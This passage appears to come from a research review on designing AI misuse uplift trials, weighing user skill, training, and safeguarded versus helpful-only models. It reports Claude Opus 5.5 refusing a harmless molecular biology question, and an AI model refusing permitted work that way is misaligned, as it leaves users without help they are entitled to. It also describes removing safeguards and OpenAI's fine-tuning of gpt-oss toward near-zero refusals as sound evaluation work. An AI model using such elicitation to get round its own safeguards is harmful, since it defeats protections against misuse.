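Even so, many doctors resisted the bad advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the altered ones. Assuming again that the unaltered cases went equally well in both groups, accuracy on the altered cases was *x*, where

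(90.5 + *x*) ÷ 2 = 76.1, so *x* ≈ 62%.

Doctors who copied every recommendation would have scored close to zero on the altered cases if the errors affected the main diagnosis. Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course probably still got most of these cases right but lost a good deal of accuracy.

The trial does not show whether the course made the doctors more or less trusting of the AI, because every doctor had taken it. An untrained group might have accepted more of the errors, or might have ignored the recommendations. The result is discouraging for novices doing unfamiliar laboratory work, because the doctors could check the advice against their medical knowledge, and even with about two days of instruction in AI they were not fully protected from its errors.

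### Where conversations with the public went wrong

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people with neither medical training nor a course in AI to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked. The participants read medical scenarios and had to identify a condition that might be responsible and decide what to do, such as seek urgent care.

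Bean and colleagues found that the models, when given the scenarios directly, identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. Neither result was better than the control group's.

The loss was much larger for conditions than for actions. One likely reason is that people can often choose correctly between a few actions through common sense or luck, but are unlikely to name an unfamiliar condition without help.

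The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what had happened. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect answers. As in the Active Site transcripts, the two kinds of failure are hard to separate.

Leaving out relevant symptoms is only partly due to a lack of AI proficiency, because deciding which symptoms are relevant takes medical knowledge. But a practiced AI user would know to paste in everything available, or to tell the model to ask questions before answering. A prompting course could teach users to include more than seems relevant, which might help with the lack of both AI proficiency and medical knowledge.

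Of the trials in other fields, this one comes closest to the situation of a novice asking for help at a laboratory bench, because participants had to decide what to tell the model. However, they had less reason to persist than the novice would, and they used older models. 2026 models handle poor prompts better, so the same people might miss less of the information the model could provide.

Standard benchmarks and simulated conversations had not predicted these failures. A research team that simulates participants with a second model may overestimate uplift, because the simulated user may describe the problem more completely than a real one would.

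### Did inexperience explain the programmers' slowdown?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's trial with 16 programmers, who worked on large software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

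Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and after the study they thought it had saved 20%.

Nearly all participants in METR's trial had used language models before, most for tens or hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor, so a natural objection is that they did not know how to use the tool. METR gave them basic live training and checked that they could prompt Cursor to edit their code, accept changes and return to an earlier version. It also gave them feedback during the study.

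Becker and colleagues found that programmers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who had not. The slowdown was similar when the analysis left out each person's first eight tasks with AI, so learning the basics does not fully explain it. More practice made no clear difference during the first 50 hours of use.

In the original analysis, AI saved about 25% of the time for programmers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, but that estimate came from a single programmer. After publication, a second programmer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed this programmer down, and adding their tasks to the group reduced the estimated saving to roughly zero.

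The trial is therefore good evidence that a lack of basic skill did not cause the slowdown, but it provides very little evidence about expert users. In a reply quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, one of the study's authors agreed that some skills might appear only after hundreds of hours. The author added that studying people with that much experience is a problem because, if they get worse at programming without AI, the measured benefit of AI rises even if they are no better at using it.

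Knowledge of the subject seemed to matter more. The slowdown was greater on tasks the programmers knew well, and several said AI was most useful for unfamiliar work. This could mean that a biology novice has more to gain from AI than an expert, but the result may not carry over, because a programmer doing unfamiliar work can still run the code to see whether it works, while a laboratory novice may wait days to find out.

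METR began a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who were free to use newer tools. METR (2026) estimated that AI saved the returning group 18% of their time (from 38% saved to 9% lost) and the new group 4% (from 15% saved to 9% lost).

The returning programmers' change from a slowdown to an apparent speedup is weak evidence that practice helped, because the models and agents had also improved, only ten of the original 16 took part, and the interval is consistent with no benefit. METR also considers the estimates unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they chose. More programmers now refused to do half their work without AI, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

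Holding back tasks can distort the result. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. The true saving is 20%. If the programmer withholds two of the four tasks that AI helps with, AI helps with only two of the remaining eight, and the measured saving falls to 12.5%.

Misuse trials could lose skilled users in the same way. Someone who relies on AI every day may not want to join an eight-week study with an even chance of being barred from using it. The volunteers would then be less proficient than the population the researchers meant to study. Random assignment would not correct this, because the skilled users would have declined before anyone was assigned.

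Differences between experienced users can also be large. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts from seven technical staff who all used Claude Code. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and the estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold between individuals. METR regards these figures as soft upper bounds and thinks the true productivity gains are much smaller. The seven staff worked on different tasks, so it is unclear how much of the range reflects skill.

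### How much training is enough?

None of these trials compared a short course with a long one, so there is no good estimate of how much training people need. A set of videos and documents improved the consultants' work slightly on tasks that suited GPT-4. The large gains in Pakistan followed 20 hours of instruction, but nobody knows whether two hours would have done as well. Dozens of hours of practice with Cursor made no visible difference to METR's programmers, who had used language models before.

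The content of a course may matter more than its length. In the business case, the Oxford conversations and the Active Site cloning task, people needed to give the model the right information and notice when its answer was wrong. Advice on wording a request does little to help people notice wrong answers. Practice on examples of convincing model mistakes might help more, though none of these trials compared the two kinds of course.

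The researchers did not retest trained participants months later, so it is also unknown how long the benefits of training last. Some lessons will go out of date as models change, especially tricks for working around a particular model's weaknesses. The habit of checking important claims against another source should remain useful for longer, but people may abandon it if the model is usually right.

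The evidence that training can create misplaced trust is only suggestive. The consultants' experiment is the only one that randomized training and measured performance on a task where the model was misleading, and its result was not statistically significant. The trial with Pakistani doctors showed that training does not eliminate misplaced trust. To find out whether training makes it worse, researchers would have to give trained and untrained people model output with planted errors, then count both the errors each group accepted and the good suggestions it rejected. Both counts are needed because a course that made people distrust everything would reduce the errors they accepted but also reduce uplift.

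Weak measures of AI proficiency make all these questions harder to answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with prompt engineering and with how language models work, and how often they used ChatGPT. Goh and colleagues asked only about frequency of use, and METR asked for hours of use. But someone can use a chatbot every day to write emails and never learn to question its answers. In METR's trial, the apparent benefit of long practice disappeared when one participant's report of Cursor experience was corrected.

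People's own sense of how much AI helps them is no better as a measure. METR's programmers had years of experience in estimating their work, yet they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Grouping novices in a trial by how confident they feel with AI may mostly separate them by optimism.

A short practical test would measure proficiency more directly. Before assigning participants to arms, researchers could give them all the same model and a few problems unrelated to the trial. Some problems would leave out information that the participant has to find and supply, and others would come with a wrong answer from the model that a careful reader could catch. Separate scores for asking the model and checking its answers would show which skill a person lacks. Because the test would provide a little training, everyone would have to take it, including the people who then work without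 AI.

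## Designs that separate the user's skill from the model's contribution

Researchers who want to know how much an uplift result depends on users' skill must plan for that before assigning participants to arms. Several designs can help, but some require far more resources than others.

### Training everyone before assignment

The cheapest option is to give all participants the same course in using AI before assigning them to arms, as Active Site did, so that any biology the course teaches benefits both arms. The course may also help the weakest users most, which would reduce the variation in skill within the AI arm. Most of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought that trials of a model's maximum capability should use people who have had such training or already know the tools.

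The trial then measures uplift only among trained people, and a small result could mean either a weak model or a weak course.

Researchers could remove some of this doubt by having participants practice until they pass a practical test, instead of for a set number of hours. Only those who passed would be assigned to an arm, so people who gave up during practice would not make the arms less comparable. The result would apply only to people able and willing to pass the test.

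Measuring participants' skill with AI takes more than a quiz on the course material. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) followed two groups of trainees in a robotics program that included a course for AI users. Their quiz scores clearly rose, but their scores on two broader tests of AI literacy did not rise significantly (p = 0.165 and 0.28). The first group had only 13 trainees, so the study could have missed a real improvement. Still, people can evidently learn what a course covers without showing much progress on a general test.

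### Testing proficiency and stratifying

Researchers can use stratified randomization, in which they test participants' AI proficiency beforehand, sort them into bands by score, and randomize within each band. With 40 people in the top band, 20 would go to each arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring both AI literacy and knowledge of the subject before assignment. For trials with fewer than 500 people, it also recommends randomizing in small blocks within each band, which keeps the arms balanced as recruitment continues.

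Ability alone and ability with AI are worth measuring separately because one only partly predicts the other. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analyzed the answers of 667 people to questions in math, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered some questions alone, then others with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation between ability alone and ability with AI was 0.34 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.54). It was 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three, which gives a better measure of their unaided ability. Even at the top of that estimate's interval, ability alone would leave 38% of the variation in ability with AI unexplained. A biology test would therefore be a poor substitute for a test of AI proficiency.

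Three questions were too few to rank individuals, and Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about any particular person. A test that sorts participants into bands would need more questions. Riedl and Weidmann also found that people whose prompts showed more awareness of what information the AI had did better with AI, but not detectably better alone. This supports including problems where the participant has to notice that the model lacks information.

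Stratifying by proficiency balances the arms and also helps researchers estimate the interaction, which is how much the effect of AI access changes with proficiency. They should estimate it directly instead of testing the effect in each band and comparing which results are significant. Suppose that access raises scores by 12 points among proficient users and 8 points among the rest, each with a margin of error of 10 points. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but the 4-point difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

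It also helps to recruit equal numbers of proficient and less proficient people. The variance of the estimated interaction is proportional to the sum of one over each group's share of the sample, which is

1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4 with equal groups, and 1/0.2 + 1/0.8 = 6.25 if only 20% are proficient.

The unequal trial therefore needs about 56% more people to reach the same precision. Equal groups will not reflect each group's share of the population, but researchers can correct for that afterward by weighting each group's gain by that share.

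Stratification can't show that skill caused the larger gain. Proficiency wasn't randomly assigned, and proficient users may also be more persistent or better educated. If they gain 25 points more than others, a course that made everyone proficient might raise the others' gain by much less than 25 points.

### Crossing access with training

To find out what training adds, researchers have to randomize it. A two-by-two, or factorial, design assigns people to AI or no AI, and separately to training or no training. Suppose that the four groups have these success rates:

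| | No AI | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10% | 15% |
| Trained | 10% | 25% |

Access to AI adds 15 − 10 = 5 points for untrained people and 25 − 10 = 15 points for trained people, so the interaction is 15 − 5 = 10 points. A trial that trained nobody would have found an uplift of 5 points, and one that trained everybody would have found an uplift of 15 points. Each result would have been correct for that trial's participants.

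The group with training but no AI shows whether the course teaches the subject as well as the tool. If that group's success rate were 14%, AI access would add only 11 percentage points for trained people, and the interaction between training and access would fall to 6 points. A trial that trained only its AI arm would have compared 25% with 10% and attributed all 15 points to AI, including the 4 that came from ordinary teaching.

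The drawback is the sample size. In the table, the average effect of access is (5 + 15) ÷ 2 = 10 points, the same as the interaction, but estimating the interaction equally precisely takes about four times as many people. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, explains why. Let *N* be the number of participants, divided equally among the four groups, and σ the standard deviation of the outcome within a group. The average effect compares one half of the participants with the other half, so its standard error is 2σ/√*N*. The interaction is a difference between two differences, each based on only half the participants, so its standard error is 4σ/√*N*, twice as large. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people.

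With the success rates in the table, a trial would need about 390 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect at the usual 0.05 threshold, and about 1,550 to have the same chance of detecting the interaction. Active Site spent roughly $12,400 per participant. At that rate, the larger trial would cost about $19 million. Even with 1,550 people, the trial would have only a 56% chance of detecting the 5-point effect among untrained people.

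The factor of four applies only when the interaction is as large as the average effect. The 16 in the post's title is for an interaction half that size, such as when one group gains 15 points and another gains 25. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the figure of four without this condition, so a team that relied on it could recruit far too few people.

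The guidelines also recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, which would raise the required sample from 1,550 to about 2,600. The stricter threshold is a sensible protection against false alarms, but in misuse trials, as OpenAI argued, missing a real effect may be worse.

A small factorial trial could miss the benefit of training or exaggerate it. If Active Site had divided its 153 participants among these four groups, it would have had about a 14% chance of detecting the 10-point interaction. An estimate would have needed to reach about 22 points to be statistically significant, so any significant estimate of the benefit of training would have been at least twice the true size.

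*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which reports a pilot by Los Alamos researchers, goes further and argues that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies, which should instead aim to describe in detail how AI changes people's behavior. This is good advice for a trial with ten people, but it is less convincing as a general rule because developers compare uplift with numerical limits when they decide which safeguards a model needs, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.

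A compromise is to drop the group with training but no AI, as the experiment with Boston Consulting Group's consultants did. Comparing 15% with 25% directly takes about 250 people per group, or 740 in total, less than half as many as the full design needs. This design assumes that the course doesn't help people without AI, which is easier to defend for a general course than for one built around biological examples.

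In a long trial, the difference between trained and untrained participants may also shrink as the untrained learn by practice. The success rate after eight weeks could then show little benefit from a course that helped a lot in the first two weeks. Recording when participants complete each step, as well as whether they finish, would help reveal this.

### Letting someone else write the prompts

Training changes participants' skill by an unknown amount. Another approach is to add an arm in which a skilled operator uses the model for participants. The participant explains the problem and does the work, while the operator chooses the model, writes the prompts and passes on the answers.

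If 30% of people in such an arm succeeded, compared with 15% of untrained and 25% of trained participants in the example above, untrained participants would lose 15 percentage points by operating the model themselves, and training would recover 10 of those points. The operator arm would also estimate the available uplift better than either of the others, although a more skilled operator might get more from the model.

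The operator's role needs strict limits. An operator who knows biology may correct the model's mistakes from memory, and the arm would then measure the operator's knowledge as well as the model's help. An operator can also encourage a discouraged participant, so a fair control arm would include a helper who searches the internet on request. Researchers could run two versions of the model arm, one in which the operator only writes prompts and one in which the operator also challenges doubtful answers. The difference in results would show how much people lose by not questioning the model's answers.

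None of the misuse trials has randomly assigned AI experts to some teams and not others. Anthropic put an AI expert in every team for its crop disease exercises, so there were no teams without one to compare. The design is expensive, and it needs several experts so that the result does not depend on one person's talent. Participants who share an expert also tend to succeed or fail together, which reduces the effective sample size.

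A fixed agent, meaning software that prompts the model according to the same instructions every time, is cheaper and easier to repeat. But automated prompting can be worse than an ordinary user's. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to make at least ten attempts at reproducing a picture with a randomly assigned image generator. Those with DALL-E 3 produced closer copies than those with the older DALL-E 2. When the team ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, the copies showed only 51% of that improvement. The other 49% came from people adapting their prompts to the better model.

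In a third group, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before it reached DALL-E 3, without the user's knowledge. This erased 58% of the improvement. The rewriting typically added detail, which may make a picture more attractive but does not help someone copy a particular one. A weak result from a fixed agent may therefore reflect the agent's instructions rather than the model's limits. Researchers should test the agent against skilled people before using it as a benchmark.

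An agent that only delivers answers also removes the conversation, which may be part of what helps. Riedl and Weidmann found that people talking with a model improved even on questions that the model could not answer alone. They applied the same kind of analysis to an older experiment in which people received written AI advice but could not reply to it. In that experiment, people with the advice did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. The tasks and systems also differed, so conversation may not fully explain the contrast.

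The standalone model score is still worth collecting for every task because it shows where participants did better or worse than the model. However, it predicts uplift poorly. GPT-4o's standalone accuracy was 32 percentage points higher than Llama-3.1-8B's, but the gap shrank to about six points when people worked with the models.

### Why heavy users are a poor comparison group

Treating heavy users of a model as the skilled ones and comparing their success with that of light users is an unreliable way to measure the effect of skill, because people decide for themselves how much to use the model, and their reasons affect their success. Several analyses of the Active Site data made this comparison in some form. It needs only the usage logs that an ordinary trial already keeps, while all the designs above cost money.

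Suppose that a model has no effect at all. The AI arm has 50 highly motivated people, of whom half succeed with or without AI, and 50 others, of whom one in ten succeeds. If 40 of the motivated people and 10 of the others use the model heavily, the success rates are

(40 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.1) ÷ 50 = 42% for heavy users, and
(10 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.1) ÷ 50 = 18% for light users.

Heavy users succeed more than twice as often, even though the model helped no one. Ability can also make the model falsely appear to help, if capable people are quicker to see what a model is good for.

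Heavy use by people who are stuck has the opposite effect and can hide a real benefit. These effects can also cancel each other out, so finding no link between use and success does not show that use makes no difference.

Researchers can statistically adjust for ability and motivation if they measured them before the trial, but they can't measure in advance who will get stuck in the fourth week. A sounder way to study the effect of the amount of use is to randomize it, for example by giving some of the AI arm 20 messages a day and the rest an unlimited number. The two groups would then have different access to the model but, on average, the same need for it.

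### Estimating the effect on people who used the tool

A more legitimate use of logs is to identify people in the AI arm who never used the model. OpenAI's first study had some of these non-users. The main analysis should still compare everyone assigned to the AI arm with everyone assigned to the control arm. This intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of offering AI. Dropping the non-users would bias the comparison, because the control arm also contains people who wouldn't have used the model, and nobody can identify them.

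Researchers can instead estimate the effect on compliers, the people who use the tool if offered it and do not use it otherwise:

effect on compliers = overall effect ÷ share who used the tool because they were offered it.

If the overall effect is 5 points and 50% of participants are compliers, the effect on compliers is 5 ÷ 0.50 = 10 points. The offer made no difference to the non-compliers, so the 5-point average must come entirely from the half who responded to it.

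The share in the formula is the difference in use between the arms. If 60% of the AI arm used the tool and 10% of the control arm used it against the rules, the share is 50%, not 60%.

The formula fails if the offer affects people other than through the tool. Suppose the AI arm also takes a course that raises every member's success rate by 2 points, whether or not they use AI. Only 3 of the 5 points then come from the tool, and the true effect on compliers is 3 ÷ 0.50 = 6 points, not the 10 the formula gives. The estimate could also be wrong if people in the control arm are disappointed or if participants share the model's answers with one another. The formula also assumes that nobody does the opposite of what the offer intends, such as seeking out AI only because it is forbidden.

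Partial use causes another problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of counting people as compliers if they use the assigned tool for more than 80% of their tasks. But someone who used it for half their tasks may have benefited too. If 50% of the AI arm passed the 80% mark and another 30% used the tool less often, dividing by 0.50 would credit the first group with the second group's gains. Counting any use gives 5 ÷ 0.80, or about 6 points, but this averages heavy users with people who barely opened the tool.

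Dividing by the share also increases the uncertainty. If the interval around the 5-point estimate runs from 1 to 9, the interval around the 10-point estimate runs from 2 to 18, even before allowing for uncertainty in the share. The guidelines therefore recommend the intention-to-treat result as the main one and the complier effect as a check.

The complier effect differs from the effect of skilled use, because compliers opened the tool but may have used it badly. In a trial like Active Site's, where most of the AI arm used the models to some extent, the formula would change the result very little and would not show what better prompting could have achieved.

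### Specifying the treatment and handling model updates

Each of these designs depends on researchers knowing exactly what they randomized. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, they should report the model's name, version, settings and instructions, and the design of the interface. A claim about the result should also name the population, task, comparison group and period. A trial of one model does not support a conclusion about "AI assistance" in general.

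The guidelines advise against bundling training with access to AI. Read strictly, this advice rules out training only the AI arm but allows training both arms or using the factorial design. The same principle applies to interfaces, where the guidelines suggest giving the control arm a matching screen with the AI features switched off, so that any benefit from a better layout is not counted as uplift.

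This framework is new, and its creators acknowledge that it has not been piloted or systematically reviewed by the community. Some of its advice fits short computer tasks better than laboratory work, where a matching on-screen interface would matter much less than the bench work.

The guidelines recommend fixing the version in advance for models that might change during a trial. This often requires the developer's help, and practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that they usually could not see which version they were using. They want developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study and to label every change in the model or its configuration. A team can avoid the problem by running a downloadable model on its own computers, though that may rule out the most capable models. Sending the model the same test questions every week would at least reveal many unannounced changes.

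A model update does the most damage when it reaches only some participants. Paskov and colleagues warn that the treatment then differs within the AI arm, which makes it unclear what the trial is comparing. This could easily happen if people join over several months and the later ones get a newer model. Researchers can limit the damage by assigning people to both arms throughout recruitment and recording which model version produced each answer.

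Comparing the AI arm's progress before and after an update won't show how much the new model helped, because by then people have had more practice and may have moved on to harder tasks. A team that expects a major release could give the new model to a randomly chosen half of the AI arm and keep the rest on the old one. This would allow a fair comparison of the two models among equally skilled users, although each half would be small.

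## Which setup answers which question: typical users, trained users and skilled attackers

Few research teams have the resources to test every combination of model, tools and users, so most choose one setup. The main biological and chemical trials used very different setups.

| Trial | Safeguards | Tools for the AI arm | Training in AI use | Time | Participants' AI experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
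| RAND | On | Chat window | Two-page introduction | Up to 80 hours each | One experienced person recommended per team |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, experts | Model trained not to refuse | Chat window | Training and practice | Up to 5 hours | Very few daily users |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, students | On | Chat window | Training and practice | Up to 5 hours | About half used AI daily |
| Meta, attack plan | Not reported | Search, code, document library | Not reported | 6 hours | Not reported |
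| Anthropic, acquisition plan | Removed | Research tool, extended thinking | No guidance | Up to 2 days | Not reported |
| Los Alamos | Unclear | Deep research mode | Help with prompts on request | 3 days in the lab | Unclear |
| Active Site | Classifiers off, refusal training unclear | Several companies' models, image uploads | Four-hour course | Up to 156 hours | Mixed, self-rated |
| Zhang and colleagues | On | Several companies' models, limited Deep Research | Unclear | Up to 13 hours per task | Some had tested models or written prompts |
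| Anthropic, virology protocol (Mythos Preview) | Removed | Fewer than the model had alone | Not reported | 16 hours | Not reported |

In all of these trials, the AI arm could use the internet as well as a model. None of them gave practiced AI users a helpful-only model and full tools and compared their results with those of an internet-only control arm. Anthropic later put AI experts in some of its teams, but had no control group.

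The best setup depends on whose misuse researchers are worried about. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* notes that the concept of uplift is clearer when researchers describe a particular actor, including that actor's motivations and resources. People who run and use these trials disagree about which actor to choose.

### The case for testing maximum capability

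To decide how strong a model's safeguards need to be, a developer has to know what people could do with the model if those safeguards failed. This is the main argument for removing the safeguards in a trial, providing full tools and recruiting trained users.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, supports this approach. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends keeping a "low-refusal" version of a model for testing, because safety training hides abilities that even people with modest resources might reach. Developers may also train this version further in the areas of concern. Users' techniques often improve quickly after a release, so the guidance suggests allowing a margin for improvement or treating a result as valid for only a limited time.

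Removing the safeguards is not enough if participants use the model poorly. Practitioners told McCaslin and colleagues that people in the AI arm often used the models less than the researchers had expected. McCaslin and colleagues advise testing any custom interface thoroughly before a trial and paying participants bonuses for reaching milestones, so that their motivation is closer to a determined attacker's.

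The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, also requires developers who sign it to use state-of-the-art elicitation. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being assessed. They must also give their evaluation teams suitable access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists.

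These requirements apply to model evaluations in general, and they are easier to meet with automated tests than with people. The code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Active Site's participants spent 39 working days in the laboratory, after the researchers had prepared for many months.

Maximum capability also depends on the attacker's resources. The Frontier Model Forum advises matching the elicitation effort to what realistic adversaries would invest, and a government laboratory could invest far more than a lone graduate student. A team that claims to have tested maximum capability should therefore specify which kind of attacker it assumed.

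### The case for testing the public product

Most people who might misuse a model have ordinary skill, limited patience and access only to the public version. A trial of a model without safeguards measures the effect of a version they cannot get. If typical users write vague prompts, overlook useful features or give up after a refusal, those failures belong in the measure of how much the model helps them.

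The same reasoning applies to participants' expectations. People know whether they have AI, so researchers can rarely blind them, and someone who expects a model to help may work harder or trust it more. Paskov and colleagues explain that researchers can treat this effect as a distortion or as a normal part of using AI. Researchers should try to minimize it if they want to measure the model's capability, but they have a good reason to keep it if they want to know what happens in practice.

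Testing the public product can also show how safeguards hinder legitimate users. For *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models to research a technique for preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, answered, as did the older Claude Opus 5. Quick, a molecular biologist, scored two of the open-weight models' answers at 85%, and one of those answers cost five cents. They asked only one harmless question, so the test doesn't show how often such refusals happen or whether the same models would answer a dangerous one.

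The example does show how easily a user can switch models after a refusal, so a trial that restricts participants to one product may make that product's safeguards look more protective than they are. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* proposes a design for the Active Site trial that would avoid this by giving AI models to only one arm and every other realistic tool to both.

A trial that gives participants several models estimates how much AI as a whole helps people, but a developer usually needs to know how much its own model helps. McCaslin and colleagues point out that offering several models may conflict with the purpose of a trial that informs one model's risk assessment. Governments may care more about the combined effect, since they have to deal with every model on the market.

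A trial of the public product also needs realistic participants, which is difficult when the trial is about attackers. Researchers use students, professionals or their own employees instead. McCaslin and colleagues warn that AI company employees may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and that people with security clearances may know far more about the subject. Testing the public product with typical customers is therefore different from testing it with typical attackers.

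### The case for reporting both

Testing the same model with and without safeguards would show how much the safeguards reduce uplift. Suppose that researchers randomly assign people to three groups, with these success rates:

- 10% with the internet alone,
- 18% with the safeguarded model,
- 30% with the helpful-only model.

The uplift is 18 − 10 = 8 points with safeguards and 30 − 10 = 20 points without them. The safeguards prevent 12 of the 20 points, or 60% of the uplift. The control group's score cancels out when researchers subtract one uplift from the other:

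(30 − 10) − (18 − 10) = 30 − 18 = 12.

The researchers could therefore measure the effect of the safeguards without a control group, but they would not know about the remaining 8 points of uplift, which may matter more to a regulator than the 60%.

If a developer judges a risk acceptable because of its safeguards, the EU code similarly requires it to test how well they work, including against people who try to defeat them. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that publishing results only for models with safeguards can make those models appear less dangerous than they would be if someone bypassed the safeguards.

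The subtraction works only if the safeguards are the sole difference between the two AI groups. Both groups need the same underlying model, tools, training and time, and participants must be randomly assigned to a version. If the helpful-only version is also slightly weaker at biology, as Anthropic has sometimes suspected of its own, the difference will understate what the safeguards prevent.

The result also depends on the users' skill. If the safeguards cut uplift from 20 points to 8 for novices but only from 30 to 27 for skilled users, they prevent 60% of the uplift for novices and 10% for skilled users. A developer that tested only novices could not justify applying the 60% figure to skilled attackers.

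Adding a third group of the same size increases the number of participants by half. The developer must also trust novices with an unprotected model, or at least supervise them closely. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, but readers cannot calculate the difference between groups precisely from its chart.

Reporting results for both the helpful-only model and the public product is most useful when the helpful-only model provides substantial uplift, because the decision to release the model then depends on its safeguards. If skilled users gain little even from the helpful-only model, and the trial was large enough to detect a worrying gain, a second group using the public product adds little. A trial of the public product alone is the least informative basis for choosing safeguards, because a small uplift does not show whether they are needed.

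### Why realized and available uplift differ

The result of an uplift trial depends both on how much the model can do and on how well participants use it, as Righetti points out in his post for METR. He suspects that many people are slow to learn how to use AI well.

A practitioner at an AI company similarly told Paskov and colleagues that someone who has never used generative AI will probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning about it. Hurried or weakly motivated participants may also accept the first plausible answer instead of checking it.

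A model can also provide more uplift after a trial ends, even if the model itself stays the same. Righetti expects that other people may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with later ones, and that people may combine models with different strengths. The Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) adds that agents using specialized biological software may have abilities that are not apparent when researchers test the agents and the software separately.

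A trial can also overstate how much AI would help people in reality. Researchers give participants a clear goal, a working laboratory and the right materials, and often train them to use AI. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this infrastructure removes obstacles that attackers would have to overcome.

Suppose that 15% of participants complete a laboratory task with the internet alone and 25% complete it with AI, an uplift of 10 points. If only one in ten people outside the trial could obtain a laboratory and materials, the overall success rates would be

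0.10 × 15% = 1.5% without AI, and 0.10 × 25% = 2.5% with it.

The uplift would then be 1 point. But AI might also help people obtain what they need. If it raised the share who could do so from 10% to 20%, the success rate with AI would be 0.20 × 25% = 5%, and the uplift would be 3.5 points. In both cases the trial overstates the real uplift because it supplied the laboratory, but it does so much less when AI also helps people obtain what they need.

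The choice of comparison can exaggerate the uplift too. Some developers limit the control arm to online resources from 2023 to exclude AI. This isolates what AI adds, but an attacker today can already use many other models, so the additional help from one new model may be much smaller than the uplift over an internet without AI.

### Estimating what a skilled user could obtain

Ordinary participants cannot show how much uplift is available to a skilled and determined user, but researchers can try to put limits on it.

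The best performers in the AI arm are one source of evidence, because if one person used the model to produce an excellent plan, other capable people probably could too. But a group's best score depends partly on luck and on the group's size. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of five people will be about 12 points above the average, and the best of 50 about 22 points above it. A larger trial would therefore make the same model seem more dangerous.

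The best performers may also owe their success to their own abilities. Comparing the top tenth of the AI arm with the top tenth of an equally large control arm helps with both problems, and a second task would show whether the top performers can repeat their results. The comparison still leaves few people in each group, so it needs a large trial.

The standalone model score is useful for tasks that end with a written answer. A user with the same model, tools and settings could copy its answer, so the performance available to that user should be at least as high as the standalone score. It may be higher, since people sometimes improve on a model's work. In a wet lab, the standalone score provides no such minimum, because someone still has to carry out the advice.

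Expert operators provide a more direct estimate because they show what practiced people can get from a model now, but their methods vary. The AI Security Institute has a checklist for its testers that covers fixing obvious failures, using tools properly and trying a full range of prompting techniques. The institute treats the more intuitive and creative parts of elicitation as evolving norms. Two expert teams could follow the checklist and still get different results from the same model, so the best result so far is a lower bound on what experts can get from it.

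Developers can also try to find the upper limit themselves. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. The team assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, specialized data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then made a version that almost never refused and used OpenAI's best methods to train it to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking tasks.

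On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored above the human experts. The modified version still scored below experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, despite its extra training. Wallace and colleagues also tried having several copies of the model answer each question and choosing the most common answer, but this did not help on either of the two biology tests where they used it.

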